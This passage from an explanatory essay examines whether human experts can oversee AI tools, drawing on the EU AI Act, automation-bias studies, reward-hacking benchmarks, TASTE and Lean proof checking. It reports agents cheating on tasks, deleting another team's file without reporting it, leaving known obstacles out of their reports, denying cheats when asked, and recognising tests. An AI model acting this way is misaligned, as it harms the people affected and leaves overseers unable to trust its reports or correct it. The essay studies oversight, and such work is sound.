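These duties would have applied to stand-alone systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, according to National Law Review. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products (Data Protection Report, 2026). A hospital's X-ray tool would usually fall under the later date because medical devices count as products.

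The first duty comes close to requiring tool knowledge, which is more than many employers ask of an overseer, but the article includes no way to check whether an overseer has it. Article 26 requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital might try to meet that requirement by sending an experienced radiologist on a course, but the doctors in Pakistan had also taken a course, and planted errors still misled them.

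Article 14 also warns only about relying too much on AI output. A radiologist who heeds the warning may start rejecting output that she should accept, as many professionals already did in the experiments with real advice.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether making people aware of the bias is enough. They point out that the duty to raise awareness falls mainly on developers, although employers control the working conditions that also affect how much an overseer relies on a tool. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI. The postponement gives the people writing the standards more time to do so.

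### Can people do what the rules ask?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of algorithms. The policies assume that people can provide this oversight, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. He thinks the policies can also do harm, because they make agencies feel safe using faulty algorithms and help agencies and suppliers avoid blame for the results. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

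Supporters of oversight can reply that catching some errors is better than catching none. Even the Greek teachers, who left much of a plainly wrong grade in place, corrected part of it. But an overseer can also spoil right answers. Suppose a tool is wrong on a share *e* of cases, and she corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs and spoils a share *f* of its right ones. She makes fewer errors than the tool would alone only if

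c · e > f · (1 − e).

The more accurate the tool, the better she has to be at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | She must change wrong outputs more often than right ones by a factor of at least |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment chose the right category for 45.5% of the images with wrong suggestions and a wrong category for 17.7% of those with right ones. At those rates, they would make fewer errors than the tool only if it were wrong more than 28% of the time, though they would probably overrule a better tool less often. Some errors also matter more than others. A hospital might accept several extra false alarms to catch one missed cancer, and would then want an overseer even if that person made more errors than the tool.

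Another defence of oversight is that somebody should be answerable for a decision. Holding the lawyers answerable worked reasonably well in *Mata v. Avianca*, because they could have looked up every case they cited. It works less well for a radiologist who can't see a tool's error rate and has two minutes per image. Punishing her for a missed fracture gives the supplier no reason to fix the tool. Green's objection therefore seems much stronger when the overseer has no practical way to check than when she has one and doesn't use it.

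### Experience with one model

The tools in most of the studies so far produced a probability, a category or a piece of text. Current AI systems often work as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves. They can fail by *reward hacking*, or cheating, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies whatever scores their work without doing the job as intended. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

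In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of running 20 models through 25 scenarios of this kind. These are some of the rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for the last model, from Faisal:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
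| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Someone who had learned to trust GPT-6.2 Astra and moved to Gemini 3.8 Flash would face a model that cheated almost 80 times as often in these tests. Knowing the developer doesn't help much either, as the three Google models show. An agent may well have fewer chances to cheat in normal work than in Gray Swan's scenarios, so a firm shouldn't treat these figures as its own error rates.

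If the rates in the table applied, an overseer who carefully checked 20 runs would almost certainly catch Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating. She would have an 85% chance of seeing no cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 19% chance of seeing none from Gemini 4 Neon, which cheats ten times as often. So a short trial can expose a very bad model but can't reliably separate a good one from a mediocre one. She may not have time for a longer trial, since Gray Swan lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November.

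The same model can also behave very differently in different settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so after seeing a cheat that had passed as acceptable work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated.

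Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An expert who had tested the model alone would therefore badly misjudge it in a team. The clustering also makes estimates of rare errors less reliable, because they assume that checks are independent. Three hundred clean checks from one part of a network may reveal little about another part. But an overseer who finds one cheating agent can look for others among its neighbours.

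### What the overseer gets to see

Someone who oversees an AI agent may see only its report on several hours of work, whereas a radiologist can look at the X-ray. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as their predecessor on most tests of whether models behave as intended, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, such an obstacle might be a missing file, and extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduce these omissions.

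Suppose a finance director asks an agent for total sales across 12 branches, but the file for one branch is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 and reports the result without mentioning the missing file. Her subject expertise can still help, because if she knows the business well, she may notice that the total is too low. But if the missing branch is small, the total will look normal, and nothing in the report will give her a reason to check the files. This is an error of omission, like the missing drug alerts in the prescribing experiment.

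Asking an agent whether anything went wrong may not reveal a problem. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Steven Schwartz had a simpler version of this problem when he asked ChatGPT whether an invented case was real.

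Specialists in testing AI can miss cheating too. The AI Security Institute used another language model to search records of what the agents did, and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by building shortcuts into the tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The method resembles the planted-error experiments, with the agent as the participant, and like them it gives exact counts only for what the researchers thought to plant.

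Test results may also be poor predictors of how a system behaves in use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If he is right, professional evaluators will have some of the same trouble as everyone else in judging how reliable these systems are.

### Specialists who disagree

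Sometimes an overseer can see all of the work and still can't tell whether it is good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this problem in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. They asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to judge 135 proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs, and scored it again.

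Baig and colleagues then took two proposals at a time on the same question and checked how often a researcher preferred the same one as the researchers in the other discussion pair. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
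| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't make the researchers agree more overall, but it seemed to make strong confidence a better sign that others would agree. However, the 68% figure comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. The specialists did better than the models, but they would still disagree on nearly a quarter of the pairs, even with the close calls removed.

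The 77% measures agreement, and researchers who learned the field from the same people could agree and all be wrong. The researchers in *TASTE* also had only about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, according to a calculation by a commenter on the forum LessWrong. More time might have helped, but the field mostly lacks Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, since researchers get few chances to learn which of their judgments were right. Someone who backs a weak proposal may wait years to find out, and will probably never learn what the rejected one would have achieved.

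### Underrating AI

Overseers may also have an outdated view of what AI can do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

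The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares these and other forecasts with outcomes. On three other tests of AI ability, the experts had given the results that occurred a 21% to 44% chance, and the superforecasters had given them a 7% to 20% chance.

One surprise is weak evidence, since an event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. The four misses also aren't independent, because one mistake about the pace of progress could have caused them all. Still, both groups erred in the same direction every time. The AI experts came closer on all four, which suggests that knowing the field helped.

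In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, programmers and outside experts expected too much of AI. The two results are compatible, because a model can pass a hard exam and still slow down a programmer working on a project she knows well. An overseer could plausibly make both mistakes at once, overestimating how much time the model saves her and dismissing a correct answer because she thinks the problem is too hard for it.

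### Work that a computer can check

In some fields, an expert doesn't need to judge the model. About 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with computer-checkable proof code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Lean is a program that reads a proof written as code and accepts it only if every step follows from the steps before it.

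Suppose a model attempts 1,000 proofs and only 50 are correct. Someone could not reliably pick out those 50 just by knowing when the model tends to fail. The proof checker Lean rejects the 950 incorrect ones, and the 50 it accepts are as sound as proofs from a model that never fails. If a software update halved the model's accuracy, Lean would accept fewer proofs, but they would be just as reliable.

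A mathematician still has to check that the code states the theorem she cares about. A proof can be correct but establish something slightly different, perhaps because a definition leaves out an awkward case. Checking this requires subject expertise, but it is usually much less work than reading the whole proof. For papers without proof code, she has to follow the argument herself or rely on someone who has.

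Few professions can fully check a model's work automatically. A program can confirm that a legal citation exists, but it can't determine whether the argument was worth making. Software tests can check more of the work, but an agent can pass them by cheating. An organisation that wants to rely less on its experts' opinion of a model could look for parts of the work that can be checked automatically, and save the experts' attention for the rest.

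### Who should judge reliability

For work that nobody can check this way, someone has to measure how often the model is right. Measuring this is a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense, so neither subject experts nor professional evaluators can answer it alone. Evaluators know how to draw a fair sample, count errors and notice when a model behaves differently in a test, but they may not recognize a dangerously wrong answer about chest pain.

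In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how their organisation, Forum AI, interviews senior professionals about why an AI's answer is good or bad, turns their reasons into written standards, and trains automated judges to apply them. They regard subject knowledge as "necessary but not sufficient" for the professionals on their panels, who must first work through practice cases, some with known scores. They also argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products.

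In a trial on AI answers about the news, the automated judges matched the experts' verdicts well and did much better than a leading model without the experts' standards. But Forum AI has an interest in showing that such evaluation works, and the trial measured whether the judges reproduced the experts' opinions, including any blind spots the experts share. Copying those blind spots may be tolerable for news sources, but specialists agree so little about research proposals that it's unclear what an automated judge should copy.

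SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by its biosecurity specialists, who had about three weeks with the model before release. They tested versions with and without the outer safeguards that normally screen users' requests. Without those safeguards, an early version rarely refused a set of requests that the model itself should have refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all.

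The experts knew from their subject expertise which requests were dangerous, but to find the weakness they also needed access to a non-public version, a fixed set of requests for counting refusals, and results from earlier models for comparison. A biologist using the finished product would have seen only refusals, because the outer safeguards worked throughout.

This suggests that subject experts should decide what counts as a serious error and which cases matter, while evaluators measure how often the errors happen. The expert who oversees the model then has a record of its failures instead of relying on memory. She is still responsible for noticing what the tests left out, such as a new kind of patient.

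Institutions should also measure how well experts oversee these tools. Green proposes that government agencies show evidence that their form of human oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. A hospital could run a similar check by planting known errors among a tool's outputs, then counting how many errors its radiologists catch and how many correct outputs they overrule. It would have to repeat the test after each major update to the tool.
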